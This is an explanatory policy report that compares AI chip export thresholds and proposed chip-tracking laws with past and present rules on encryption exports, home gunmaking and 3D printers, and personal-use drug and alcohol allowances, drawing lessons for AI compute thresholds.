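| RTX 5090D | Gaming, China | 4,750 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,800 |

The same threshold may affect gamers who travel. The general restrictions on licence exceptions allow only a short list of exceptions for controlled AI chips, and products containing them, going to China and many other countries. The list does not include the baggage and consumer-device exceptions, and an April 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024) confirmed that no unlisted exceptions apply. A person flying to Beijing with a desktop computer that contains a full RTX 5090 therefore cannot rely on the baggage exception, even if they only want to play games.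 They could take a gaming laptop, because the laptop version of the RTX 5090 is below the 4,800 threshold.

Tourists might be able to use another exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which the Bureau of Industry and Security offers for many chips on the control list. The exporter must notify the Bureau before sending a chip to China, and the Bureau can then require a licence. This procedure is reasonable for a company with a compliance department, but few tourists are likely to know it exists.

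### The small-order exception of 2025

The United States briefly had an exemption for small quantities of AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world. Under the exemption, many foreign buyers could each have received up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a license, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s or 4,000 RTX 5090s.

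Under an annual cap, ten orders of 200 chips count the same as one order of 2,000, which deals with one weakness of the MTOPS limits. But officials have to know whether two recipients are really the same buyer. The amount allowed was small only by the standards of the largest companies. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six months.

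The exception was never really tested, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Parts of the rule were still in the published regulations in July 2026, including two other exceptions it created for controlled AI chips, so someone reading the regulations could misunderstand what the government enforces.

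### Proposals to track chips

A licence requirement helps only if chips stay where their buyers said they would go. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to check whether advanced chips have reached a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill.

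The Chip Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026, and no federal law yet required chips to report their location. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* on 18 November that negotiations over the defence bill were continuing and that the final text should appear in December.

The requirement might exempt gaming cards, as it would in a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) covers the chips and computers on the existing control list, but exempts products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and any chip inside the United States. An RTX 5090 in an American home would be exempt on both grounds, and the same card in Germany would be exempt on the first.

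Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would choose among several methods of checking where chips are. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site, a trusted company could confirm that it still had the chips, or the chips could exchange signals with a server at a known location to show roughly how far away they were. The department could not use the law to demand a remote kill switch or physical changes to the chips for tracking. These limits would protect data-centre owners too.

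The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account. If tracking is cheap and needs only software, the case for leaving out gaming cards would depend less on practicality and more on privacy, since a record of a gaming card's location would often show where a person lives.

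The proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) goes further than today's rules in exempting gaming hardware. It would require a licence to send advanced chips to China and several other countries, and would prohibit exports of the most powerful ones. It uses the same exclusion for products not meant for data centres, but without an upper limit on performance. The RTX 5090 is controlled today because it scores more than 4,800. The new licence requirement would not apply to it, whatever its score, as long as it remained a gaming product.

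### Products built to fit the line

A rule based on a product's design has advantages for home users. Officials can apply it to a few manufacturers and exporters instead of millions of owners, so they do not have to inspect anyone's computer or ask what it is for. A manufacturer knows before it sells a product whether the rule covers it, and the customer usually does not have to do anything.

The distinction also reflects technical differences. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the RTX 5090, and much faster connections to neighbouring chips. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, so these features make data-centre chips more useful than a comparison of raw speed suggests. A designer can also reduce a chip's AI performance without slowing games much. The RTX 5090D, which NVIDIA made for China in 2025, had as many cores and as much memory as the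 RTX 5090, but its advertised AI speed was 29% lower, which brought its TPP down to 4,750.

A company can design a product to fall just under a control's limit. The first AI chip controls, in 2022, applied only to chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which was as fast as its A100 chip but had slower connections. A year later the government dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 under the controls. NVIDIA's 4090D and 5090D then came within 2% of the next limit. In August 2025 NVIDIA introduced a second version of the 5090D with less memory, which could move 1,344 gigabytes of data per second, just under the limit of 1,400 that Mast's amendment would set.

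Designing a product to stay within a limit is legal, and the results are not necessarily bad for the regulator. Each of these products was less useful for AI than the one it replaced, so the rules partly worked by making manufacturers remove some dangerous capability. But a small reduction in each chip does little to stop a buyer who can get more of them. A hundred RTX 4090s, at 5,285 points each, are equivalent to about 112 of the permitted RTX 4090Ds.

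Owners can also change a product after the sale. Workshops in China have moved the processors from RTX 4090s to new circuit boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount, and added coolers that fit in servers. Software restrictions may not last either. In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. It then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and by the following year miners had found ways around the limit on others.

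"Marketed" is an even weaker test than "designed" here. NVIDIA has prohibited most data-centre use in the software licence for its gaming cards since 2017. That restriction is evidence that NVIDIA does not market the cards for data centres, but it did not prevent the bulk purchases for AI servers that TweakTown reported in 2026. Under Huizenga's text, a server full of RTX 5090s in Singapore could be exempt because of how NVIDIA advertised the cards, regardless of how the server's owner used them.

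The 4,800 limit has not changed since 2023, while gaming cards have become faster. The MTOPS limits failed because of the same problem. The RTX 5090 is already above the limit, and the next card down, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600. A successor to the 5080 that is a third faster would also be on the control list.

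## How did encryption law come to leave individuals alone?

US export controls on encryption software started out stricter than those on computers and became much looser. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States listed most encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide messages that American agencies wanted to read. Americans could use any encryption within the country, but they needed a licence to send an encryption program abroad. Until early 1996, they also needed one to take a program on a business trip abroad. By 2000, a programmer could post encryption code on the internet after sending the government an email.

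### Key length

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. An attacker who knows how an encryption program works but does not have the key can try every possible key until one produces a readable message. This is called a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Each added bit doubles the search, because every key on the old list becomes two, one with a 0 at the end and one with a 1. Going from 40 bits to 56 therefore multiplies the attacker's work by

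2¹⁶ = 65,536

The longer key costs the person encrypting the message almost nothing.

The US rules of the 1990s set limits of both 40 and 56 bits on key length. Fifty-six bits was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the federal government adopted in 1977 and many banks still used twenty years later.

### The personal-use exemption of 1996

The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (February 1996) let citizens and permanent residents take encryption products abroad temporarily without a licence. They could take one copy of each program for their own use, and had to keep it with them or lock it somewhere secure, such as a hotel room. They could not copy, sell or demonstrate it, send it electronically, or take it to embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran.

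Travellers also had to keep a record of each trip for five years, listing the countries visited and certifying that they had no reason to think anyone had stolen or copied the software. They had to report any theft or copying to the State Department within ten days of getting home. Customs officers could ask to inspect the product, but copying a program leaves the original unchanged, so the exemption depended mostly on travellers' honesty.

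### Limits on what companies could sell

At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export control list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) replaced the personal-use exemption with the department's exceptions for baggage and temporary exports. A rule in the Federal Register (1998) clarified that travellers could use the baggage and tools-of-trade exceptions worldwide.

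Companies faced tighter limits. They could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single government review, which could take as little as seven days. For 56-bit keys, they also had to promise to develop or sell products with "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The bureau checked each company's progress every six months, and the arrangement was due to end after two years. The bureau decided case by case whether to license products with longer keys and no key recovery.

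The bureau also withdrew some of the usual exemptions. Encryption no longer qualified for the de minimis rule, which exempts foreign products containing small amounts of US content. Companies could not argue that similar software was already available abroad, because President Clinton had determined that American exports might do harm even if it was. The rules exempted encryption source code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type or scan the code into a computer. The bureau reserved the option of controlling printed code that was easy to scan.

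### Breaking DES with home computers

In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold encryption products, began offering prizes for finding the keys to a series of secret messages. Volunteers using more than 5,000 computers soon found a 48-bit key in just over 13 days, according to Harper (1997), in *48 bit challenge broken*. The DES prize was for a 56-bit key, a search 256 times as large.

Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, wrote a program that tested DES keys whenever a computer was idle, and invited people to run it. The project, DESCHALL, found the key on 17 June 1997, four months after its public announcement. Verser (1997), in *DESCHALL Press Release*, counted about 78,000 participating computers by their internet addresses, with a peak of about 14,000 in a day. At their fastest they tested 7 billion keys per second. They had searched almost a quarter of the possible keys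 when an ordinary Pentium with 16 megabytes of memory found the right one. That computer alone would have needed about 9,000 years to try every key.

US export rules also applied to the search program, so the organisers let only people in the United States and Canada download it. A rival group in Sweden, which had no such restriction, started well after DESCHALL but still searched nearly 10 quadrillion keys, more than half as many as DESCHALL did.

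Later searches were much faster. Distributed.net, another network of volunteers, broke a second DES message in 41 days in early 1998. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke another in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The two groups worked together on the next contest in January 1999. EFF (1999) reported that its machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, testing 245 billion keys per second by the end.

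The table shows how long trying every key would take at these speeds. On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. The home PC speed of about a million keys per second is the figure for a 200 MHz Pentium in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (1998), by Curtin and Dolske, two of DESCHALL's organisers.

| Key length | Possible keys | One home PC in 1997 | DESCHALL at its peak | January 1999 search |
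|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days | 3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years | 11 hours | 19 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 4 months | 3.4 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580,000 years | 84 years | 2.4 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²¹ years | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Experts already knew that DES was weak. Curtin and Dolske cite a design for a million-dollar machine that would find a key in 35 minutes on average, so a government or a rich criminal could break DES without the help of volunteers. DESCHALL showed publicly that people with almost no money could also find a key. This undermined the 56-bit export limit, because a foreign bank that bought the strongest American product generally available for export was now exposed to many more potential attackers than American intelligence agencies.

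### Bernstein and Junger

While the volunteers were searching for keys, two professors were challenging the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein had developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he would need a licence to publish his paper, his source code or his instructions in English. The department later said the paper was exempt.

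Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. Bernstein considered this distinction absurd, and used Snuffle to show that a programmer could build an encryption system around any of several published hash functions.

A federal judge ruled for Bernstein in August 1997. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she barred the government from enforcing the rules against him or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended the order during the government's appeal.

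In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges agreed with her. They found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They therefore treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow this, and here officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, take as long as they liked once they had referred an application to the president, and avoid court review. The judges called their ruling narrow because it did not cover all software, and they gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought that most people want encryption code for its function rather than the ideas it expresses, and that exporting it is therefore conduct, which the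 government can regulate more freely.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months after issuing it, on 30 September 1999, and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. The case went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003. People still cite the 1999 opinion for the principle that code is speech, but it is not a binding precedent.

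Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The government told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can outweigh free speech, and that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new ones.

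### The limits disappear, 2000 to 2021

The new rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses in most of the world, usually after a technical review. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, but sales of widely available retail products did not. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code without a review if they emailed the bureau a copy or its internet address. The bureau also said that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country.

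The White House had announced the policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won in the appeal court, so the litigation may have contributed. The bureau justified the policy by saying it would protect privacy, promote electronic commerce and help American companies sell abroad, while still supporting law enforcement and national security.

The 2000 rules also adopted a change from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export controls. The Arrangement's mass-market note exempts products that shops sell to the general public. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—“Information Security”*, a local version of the Wassenaar list, has the same tests of retail sale and easy installation as the US exception for consumer devices. It also requires that users cannot easily change the product's encryption. A separate note exempts products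 that people carry for their personal use, without the paperwork required in 1996.

At first the mass-market note covered only keys of up to 64 bits. The Wassenaar countries then removed the limit, and the United States followed with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). That rule still required a 30-day review for mass-market products with longer keys. Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021) describes a March 2021 change that ended some of the remaining notification and reporting requirements for mass-market products and for published code that uses standard encryption.

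### What remains controlled

The control list still includes encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, which covers almost all modern encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* (last updated February 2025) requires a licence to export a listed item anywhere except Canada, unless an exception applies. Most items qualify for an exception, and the requirement doesn't cover mass-market products. The remaining controls mainly affect specialised products, such as tools for breaking encryption, and sales to some foreign governments and sanctioned countries.

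Published encryption source code is outside the regulations, but programmers must still notify the government by email if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* is less clear. It describes the email as a condition for published encryption code in general, so a hobbyist who relies on it may send one unnecessarily. Under the same guidance, a new product does not become exempt just because it contains open-source code.

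### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI training code resembles encryption code in that developers publish it, people everywhere copy it, and no government can recall the copies. A law that required a licence to publish training code would face the objections that Bernstein and Junger raised, and it would probably achieve little. But both cases were about publishing code, and they did not decide whether anyone has a right to run it or to own a computer powerful enough to do so.

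The key-length limits became outdated, as did the MTOPS limits on computers. The export limit for ordinary mass-market software rose from 40 bits in 1996 to 64 in 2000, and there was no limit from 2002. An AI threshold in FLOP is also a fixed number, so advances in technology can make it outdated too.

The main difference between encryption and AI development is that encryption needs no special hardware. Anyone who copied a 128-bit encryption program in 1999 could use it at full strength on a home computer, so officials had nothing to control except the software. Someone who copies a leading developer's training code still needs an industrial-scale cluster to train a comparable model, and governments can regulate the sale of the chips and inspect the buildings that hold them. Finished open-weight models are more like encryption, because people can copy them as easily as any other file.

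Pooling is also easier for key searches than for AI training. Each key is a separate problem, so DESCHALL's computers hardly needed to communicate. An old PC with a 28.8-kilobit modem connection could coordinate about 10,000 of them. Computers training a model together have to keep exchanging results. Sending a compressed 200-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 405B once over that modem connection would take almost two years.

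DESCHALL showed that 56-bit encryption was too weak to protect its users, which was a reason to allow longer keys. If volunteers pooled their home computers to train a dangerous AI model, lawmakers would instead have a reason to restrict computers that the law had left alone.

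## How does firearms law separate the hobbyist from the manufacturer?

US firearms law separates hobbyists from companies mainly by whether they run a business. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone "engaged in the business" of making or selling guns needs a federal licence. Licensed manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number, and licensed dealers must run background checks on ordinary buyers. A person who may lawfully own a gun may generally make one for personal use with no licence, serial number or check, and federal law sets no limit on how many.

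### Livelihood and profit

The Gun Control Act defines a manufacturer as someone who regularly makes guns "with the principal objective of livelihood and profit" from selling or distributing them. This covers a gunsmith who builds rifles to order for a living, but not a retired machinist who builds a rifle every winter and keeps them all. Hobbyists who occasionally sell a gun they made have to judge for themselves whether they count as manufacturers.

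Until 2022, dealers faced the same test, so a teacher who resold guns at weekends could argue that the income was not a livelihood. That year, Congress changed the dealers' wording to "to predominantly earn a profit", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms Dealers Engaged in the Business* (2024). The Federal Register's *Definition of Engaged in the Business as a Dealer in Firearms* (2024) explains that livelihood no longer matters. Congress did not change the manufacturers' test, so a teacher who made and sold a few guns could still use the old argument.

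The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, does not count everyone who sells a gun as a dealer. ATF's *Definition of “engaged in the business as a dealer in firearms”* leaves out people who make "occasional sales" for a hobby or sell a personal collection, but sets no number of sales that counts as "occasional". In 2024 the bureau tried to make the line more predictable by listing conduct, such as repeatedly reselling guns within 30 days of buying them, that would create a presumption in civil and administrative cases that the seller was running a business.

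In May 2026, under a new administration, ATF proposed removing these presumptions because they had not affected licence applications or enforcement as expected. The bureau is also appealing against a court ruling on the 2024 rule to keep some of the rule's other provisions, such as the definitions of "purchase" and "sale". *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026) quotes the bureau's director as saying that the government should have to prove that someone is unlawfully in business.

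California law, as described in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023), requires a state licence to make more than three guns in a year or to make any gun with a 3D printer. The numerical limit is easier to follow than "occasional", but under it a collector who makes four guns and sells none counts as a manufacturer.

### Kits and unfinished parts

The freedom to make guns at home mattered less when few people had the skill. Unlicensed companies then built an industry on that freedom by selling kits of unfinished parts, without serial numbers or background checks, on the theory that the parts were not yet a firearm.

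Police now find many more of these privately made guns, often called ghost guns. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, reports that federal authorities learned of nearly 27,500 recovered in crimes in 2023, compared with about 1,600 in 2017. The Supreme Court has cited a figure of more than 19,000 for 2021. Better reporting by police may explain part of the increase, and the figures do not distinguish guns made from kits from those made with 3D printers.

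ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can "readily" complete it. Sellers of such kits need a licence and must add serial numbers and run background checks. The rule does not stop people from making guns for themselves. It lists eight factors for deciding what "readily" means, including the time, skill, tools and expense involved, but sets no cut-off for any of them, so the results are hard to predict. In its *Public Safety Advisory to All Federal Firearms Licensees* (2023), ATF said it had examined about 40 unfinished rifle receivers (the part that houses the firing mechanism) at companies' request and had classified about half of them as firearms.

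Kit makers and gun owners argued that ATF's rule went beyond the Gun Control Act. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object before it is finished, as when someone calls a flat-packed table a table before assembling it. According to CaseMine's summary, the Court also relied on the Act's express inclusion of starter guns, which cannot fire a bullet until converted. The Court applied similar reasoning to some unfinished frames and receivers.

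The ruling was narrow because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, which meant the government had to show only that the Act covered some of the products. SCOTUSblog's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* summarizes the holding as a finding that the rule is "not facially inconsistent" with the Act, so disputes over particular kits remain possible. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that an unfinished frame is not a frame and that a kit of parts is not a weapon.

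The Court had not considered whether the rule was constitutional. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), O'Connor found that the rule restricted access to the parts people needed to make guns, contrary to a historical tradition of "personal gunsmithing". If higher courts agree, making a gun at home will be a right, and Congress will no longer be able to treat it as an exemption.

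O'Connor's order protects only one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, from the rule, and it covers only some of the company's products. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) notes that the order extends to the foundation's future members. Two neighbours who want the same kit may therefore have different legal positions because only one has joined the group.

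AI laws may face a similar question about unfinished products, since two companies can divide a model's training between them without either crossing the compute threshold in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A "readily" test would close this gap by considering how much work remained when the first company released the model, but developers would find its outcome harder to predict than that of a numerical threshold.

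### Shared machines and repeated purchases

Some machine shops also used the hobbyist's freedom. A customer would bring in an unfinished part, and the shop would finish it or let the customer use its machines to do so. Each customer was making one gun for personal use, but the shop could help produce hundreds of guns without serial numbers.

ATF (2015) closed this route in Ruling 2015-1. A business that controls access to the machines is itself "engaged in the business" of manufacturing, even if the customer does some of the work. It must get a licence, mark the guns and keep records. The ruling also applies to an "association or society", so a shop cannot avoid it by calling itself a club.

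ATF's reasoning depends on a broad reading of "distribution". The Act covers people who make guns for sale or distribution, and ATF held that the shop distributes a gun when it hands the finished one back, even if the customer owned the part from the start. Its main practical argument was that any other reading would let people obtain untraceable guns through a commercial service, which the Act was meant to prevent.

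The same principle, applied to AI, would make a cloud company the developer of every model its customers trained on its chips. SB 53 puts the duties on the customer instead. That is fairer to a cloud company that cannot see what its customers do, but the company may be the only party that knows how many chips each customer has rented. The principle would be less useful against a volunteer network, because each member controls a computer at home and no business controls them all.

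ATF took a similar approach to sellers who split their kits. Its 2023 advisory describes suppliers who sold an unfinished part and the tools to complete it in different boxes, on different days or through different companies. ATF calls this structuring, and considers everything the seller makes available when deciding whether the part is a firearm.

Federal law also requires licensed dealers to report the sale of two or more handguns to the same unlicensed person within five consecutive business days. The report goes to ATF and to state or local police. It does not block the sale or make the buyer a dealer, since someone may have a good reason to buy two handguns, but it can help investigators notice a buyer who may be supplying others.

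The rule counts sales by one dealer over a short period. Someone could buy 52 pistols in a year by buying one every Monday from the same shop, or ten in one day from ten unconnected shops, without triggering a report. A rule requiring cloud companies to report large chip rentals would have the same weakness if each company counted only its own rentals.

### Duties on 3D printers

These rules apply to guns, their parts and the people who trade in them. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that regulate 3D printers and their sellers, although people also use the printers to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts. A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would instead have required a criminal background check for anyone buying a printer capable of making guns.

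New York's law, signed in May 2026, directs experts to develop standards for 3D-printer software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and blocks anything too similar. The blocking requirement cannot begin before 2029, and will start later if the experts find the technology is not ready. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using Them* (2026) reports that buyers with state and federal firearms licences may still get printers without the blocking technology. The law also bans the distribution of digital gun designs.

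California's law, which the governor approved in September, has a longer series of conditions. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has up to two years to issue its own requirements. A year after that, selling a printer that does not meet them becomes illegal. The sales ban might therefore not begin until mid-2032. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never take effect.

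Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) were stricter. They included a sales ban from December 2029 and a new crime of disabling the blocking technology to make guns, but the final law has neither. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the law also exempts existing printers. However, the ban covers anyone who sells a printer without the technology, and the text has no exception for second-hand sales. Owners could keep using their old printers but might not be able to sell them unless the department adds an exception.

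Supporters argue that printers let people who cannot legally buy a gun, such as children and convicted felons, make one in private, where ordinary gun laws are hard to enforce. *Leading the Way*, by the gun-control advocacy group Everytown, cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. A shape-recognition software company told Lieb that the technology is mature enough for the job.

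The objections concern effectiveness and privacy. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the legislation but "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that software may mistake a pipe or a wall hook for a gun part, and that checking designs online could expose private work. The National Rifle Association argues that the laws will restrict only people who obey them.

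False alarms could be a serious problem even if the software is accurate. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches it but also blocks 1% of harmless jobs. For every gun part it blocked, it would also block about 100 ordinary objects. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows why a control on a general-purpose tool mostly affects people doing nothing wrong.

Forbidden jobs would be harder to detect on a graphics card than on a printer. A printer receives the shape of the finished object, while a graphics card receives long series of multiplications, which may look much the same whether they come from a game or from AI training. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to recognise than AI training, yet miners soon got around NVIDIA's attempt to slow it on gaming cards.

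### Risks outside business

Profit is a reasonable guide to scale in gunmaking, because someone who makes thousands of guns usually intends to sell them. The same is mostly true of AI today, since few people without investors or customers could pay for 10²⁶ FLOP. But a business test would exempt a wealthy enthusiast, a political movement or a volunteer network that trained a dangerous model and gave it away. Because anyone can copy a published model, a single non-commercial release could do as much harm as a commercial one, whereas a homemade gun arms one person at a time.

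A test based on sales could also apply too late. A laboratory might train a powerful model and use it internally for months before offering it to customers. If the danger came from theft of the model or from the model's own actions, it would exist before the first sale.

Firearms law regulates the most serious risks without using the business test. Convicted felons generally may not possess a gun, even one they made themselves, and since 1986 federal law has barred private individuals from making machine guns, even for their own use. SB 53's compute threshold likewise covers non-commercial developers, although its revenue test exempts them from the stricter duties and the penalties.

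## How do drug and alcohol laws define personal use?

Firearms law lets hobbyists make as many guns as they like, provided they are not running a business. Drug and alcohol laws rely more on quantities. In some countries, the amount a person holds is evidence of how they plan to use it, while in others the law sets a fixed allowance. Under both approaches, people may combine their amounts. Legislators and courts have disagreed about whether a large group that grows for its own members still counts as personal use.

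### Ten days' supply in Portugal

Since 2001, buying or carrying drugs for personal use in Portugal has generally been an administrative offence instead of a crime. Dealing is still a crime. Law 30/2000, which made the change, covered amounts up to what an average user would take in ten days. By the daily figures in a 1996 ordinance, that is 25 grams of herbal cannabis, 2 grams of cocaine or 1 gram of heroin.

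The law left it unclear how to treat a user who had more than ten days' supply. According to a bill from Portugal's Socialist Party (PS), some legal scholars read the limit only as an indication of whether the drugs were for use or for dealing. But in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that possessing more than the limit was a crime even when the drugs were for personal use, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Portugal's Supreme Court Reestablishes Crime of Drug Use Based on Quantity*.

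Parliament returned to the scholars' reading in 2023. Under Law 55/2023, which the law firm Dantas Rodrigues reproduces, possession for personal use is an administrative offence whatever the amount, and having more than ten days' supply only indicates that the person may have another purpose. Growing even one plant for personal use remains a crime punishable by up to three months in prison.

Suppose the police stop a heavy user carrying 40 grams of cannabis. Between 2008 and 2023, this person would have been guilty of the crime of use. Today they face only an administrative penalty if the authorities believe the cannabis is for their own use. If not, the charge is dealing, which normally carries four to twelve years in prison, or one to five in minor cases. The amendment removed the offence between these two, so more now depends on judging the person's purpose. PLMJ, another Portuguese law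 firm, warns that without a maximum quantity, the police will find this difficult. They need other evidence, such as scales, cash or messages to customers.

A very low threshold can turn ordinary users into suspected dealers. A 2009 Mexican law allowed half a gram of cocaine, but dealers commonly sold it by the gram, so one typical purchase could lead to prosecution under the rules on small-scale dealing. A higher threshold makes it easier for dealers to pass as users. In Portugal, a dealer could handle 200 grams of cannabis a day by carrying 20 grams at a time and restocking ten times, and a single police search would still find less than the threshold of ten days' supply.

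The EU's systemic-risk threshold resembles the current Portuguese rule because a developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The quantity of hardware a person has would be weaker evidence of purpose than the quantity of drugs, since someone with eight graphics cards might only be rendering a film.

### A hundred gallons of beer

The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), part of the US Treasury, exempts beer from tax if an adult makes it for personal or family use and does not sell it. TTB's *Beer Production* limits this exemption to 100 gallons a year for a household with one adult and 200 for a household with two or more. TTB's *Wine for personal or family use* (2006) gives the same limits for wine. Federal law does not allow people to make spirits at home, and home distillers have challenged that ban in court.

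A hundred gallons of beer fills about 1,070 ordinary bottles, or about three a day for a year. The same volume of wine fills about 500 bottles and contains more than twice as much alcohol. The limits are simple to understand, but they measure volume, which, like a FLOP count, is only loosely related to potential harm.

The household limit stops the allowance from growing with every extra adult. Five friends who live alone can brew 500 gallons between them, but only 200 if they share a house. They can take their beer to a tasting or competition but cannot sell it there.

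Home brewers also cannot form a club and brew on its behalf, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) excludes corporations, associations and most partnerships from the tax exemption. The regulation gives no reason, but without this exclusion, a club with 1,000 members who all lived alone could claim 100,000 untaxed gallons a year, which is the output of a small commercial brewery.

### Germany's plants and grams

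Germany partly legalised cannabis on 1 April 2024. The government's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum kontrollierten Umgang mit Cannabis* (Bundestag, 2023), would have let adults possess 25 grams. The final law allows 25 grams in public and 50 at home. Possessing slightly more leads to a fine, and becomes a crime only above 30 grams in public or 60 at home. This margin protects people who make small mistakes in weighing.

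An adult may also grow three plants at home, according to Lexmea's *§ 9 KCanG*. There is no household cap like the American one, so four adults who share a flat may grow twelve plants. They may not give any of the harvest to other people. One large plant can produce more than 50 grams, so a home grower can keep to the plant limit and still exceed the gram limit.

The law requires an official evaluation, which the University Medical Centre Hamburg-Eppendorf (UKE) leads. Business of Cannabis reports that it will run until April 2028. The second interim report came out in April 2026. According to SP Chronicle's *High times or low blows*, the researchers found that legal sources were slowly displacing the illegal trade and that more users were growing their own. They found no increase in use that they could attribute to the reform. They estimated total demand at 670 to 823 tonnes a year.

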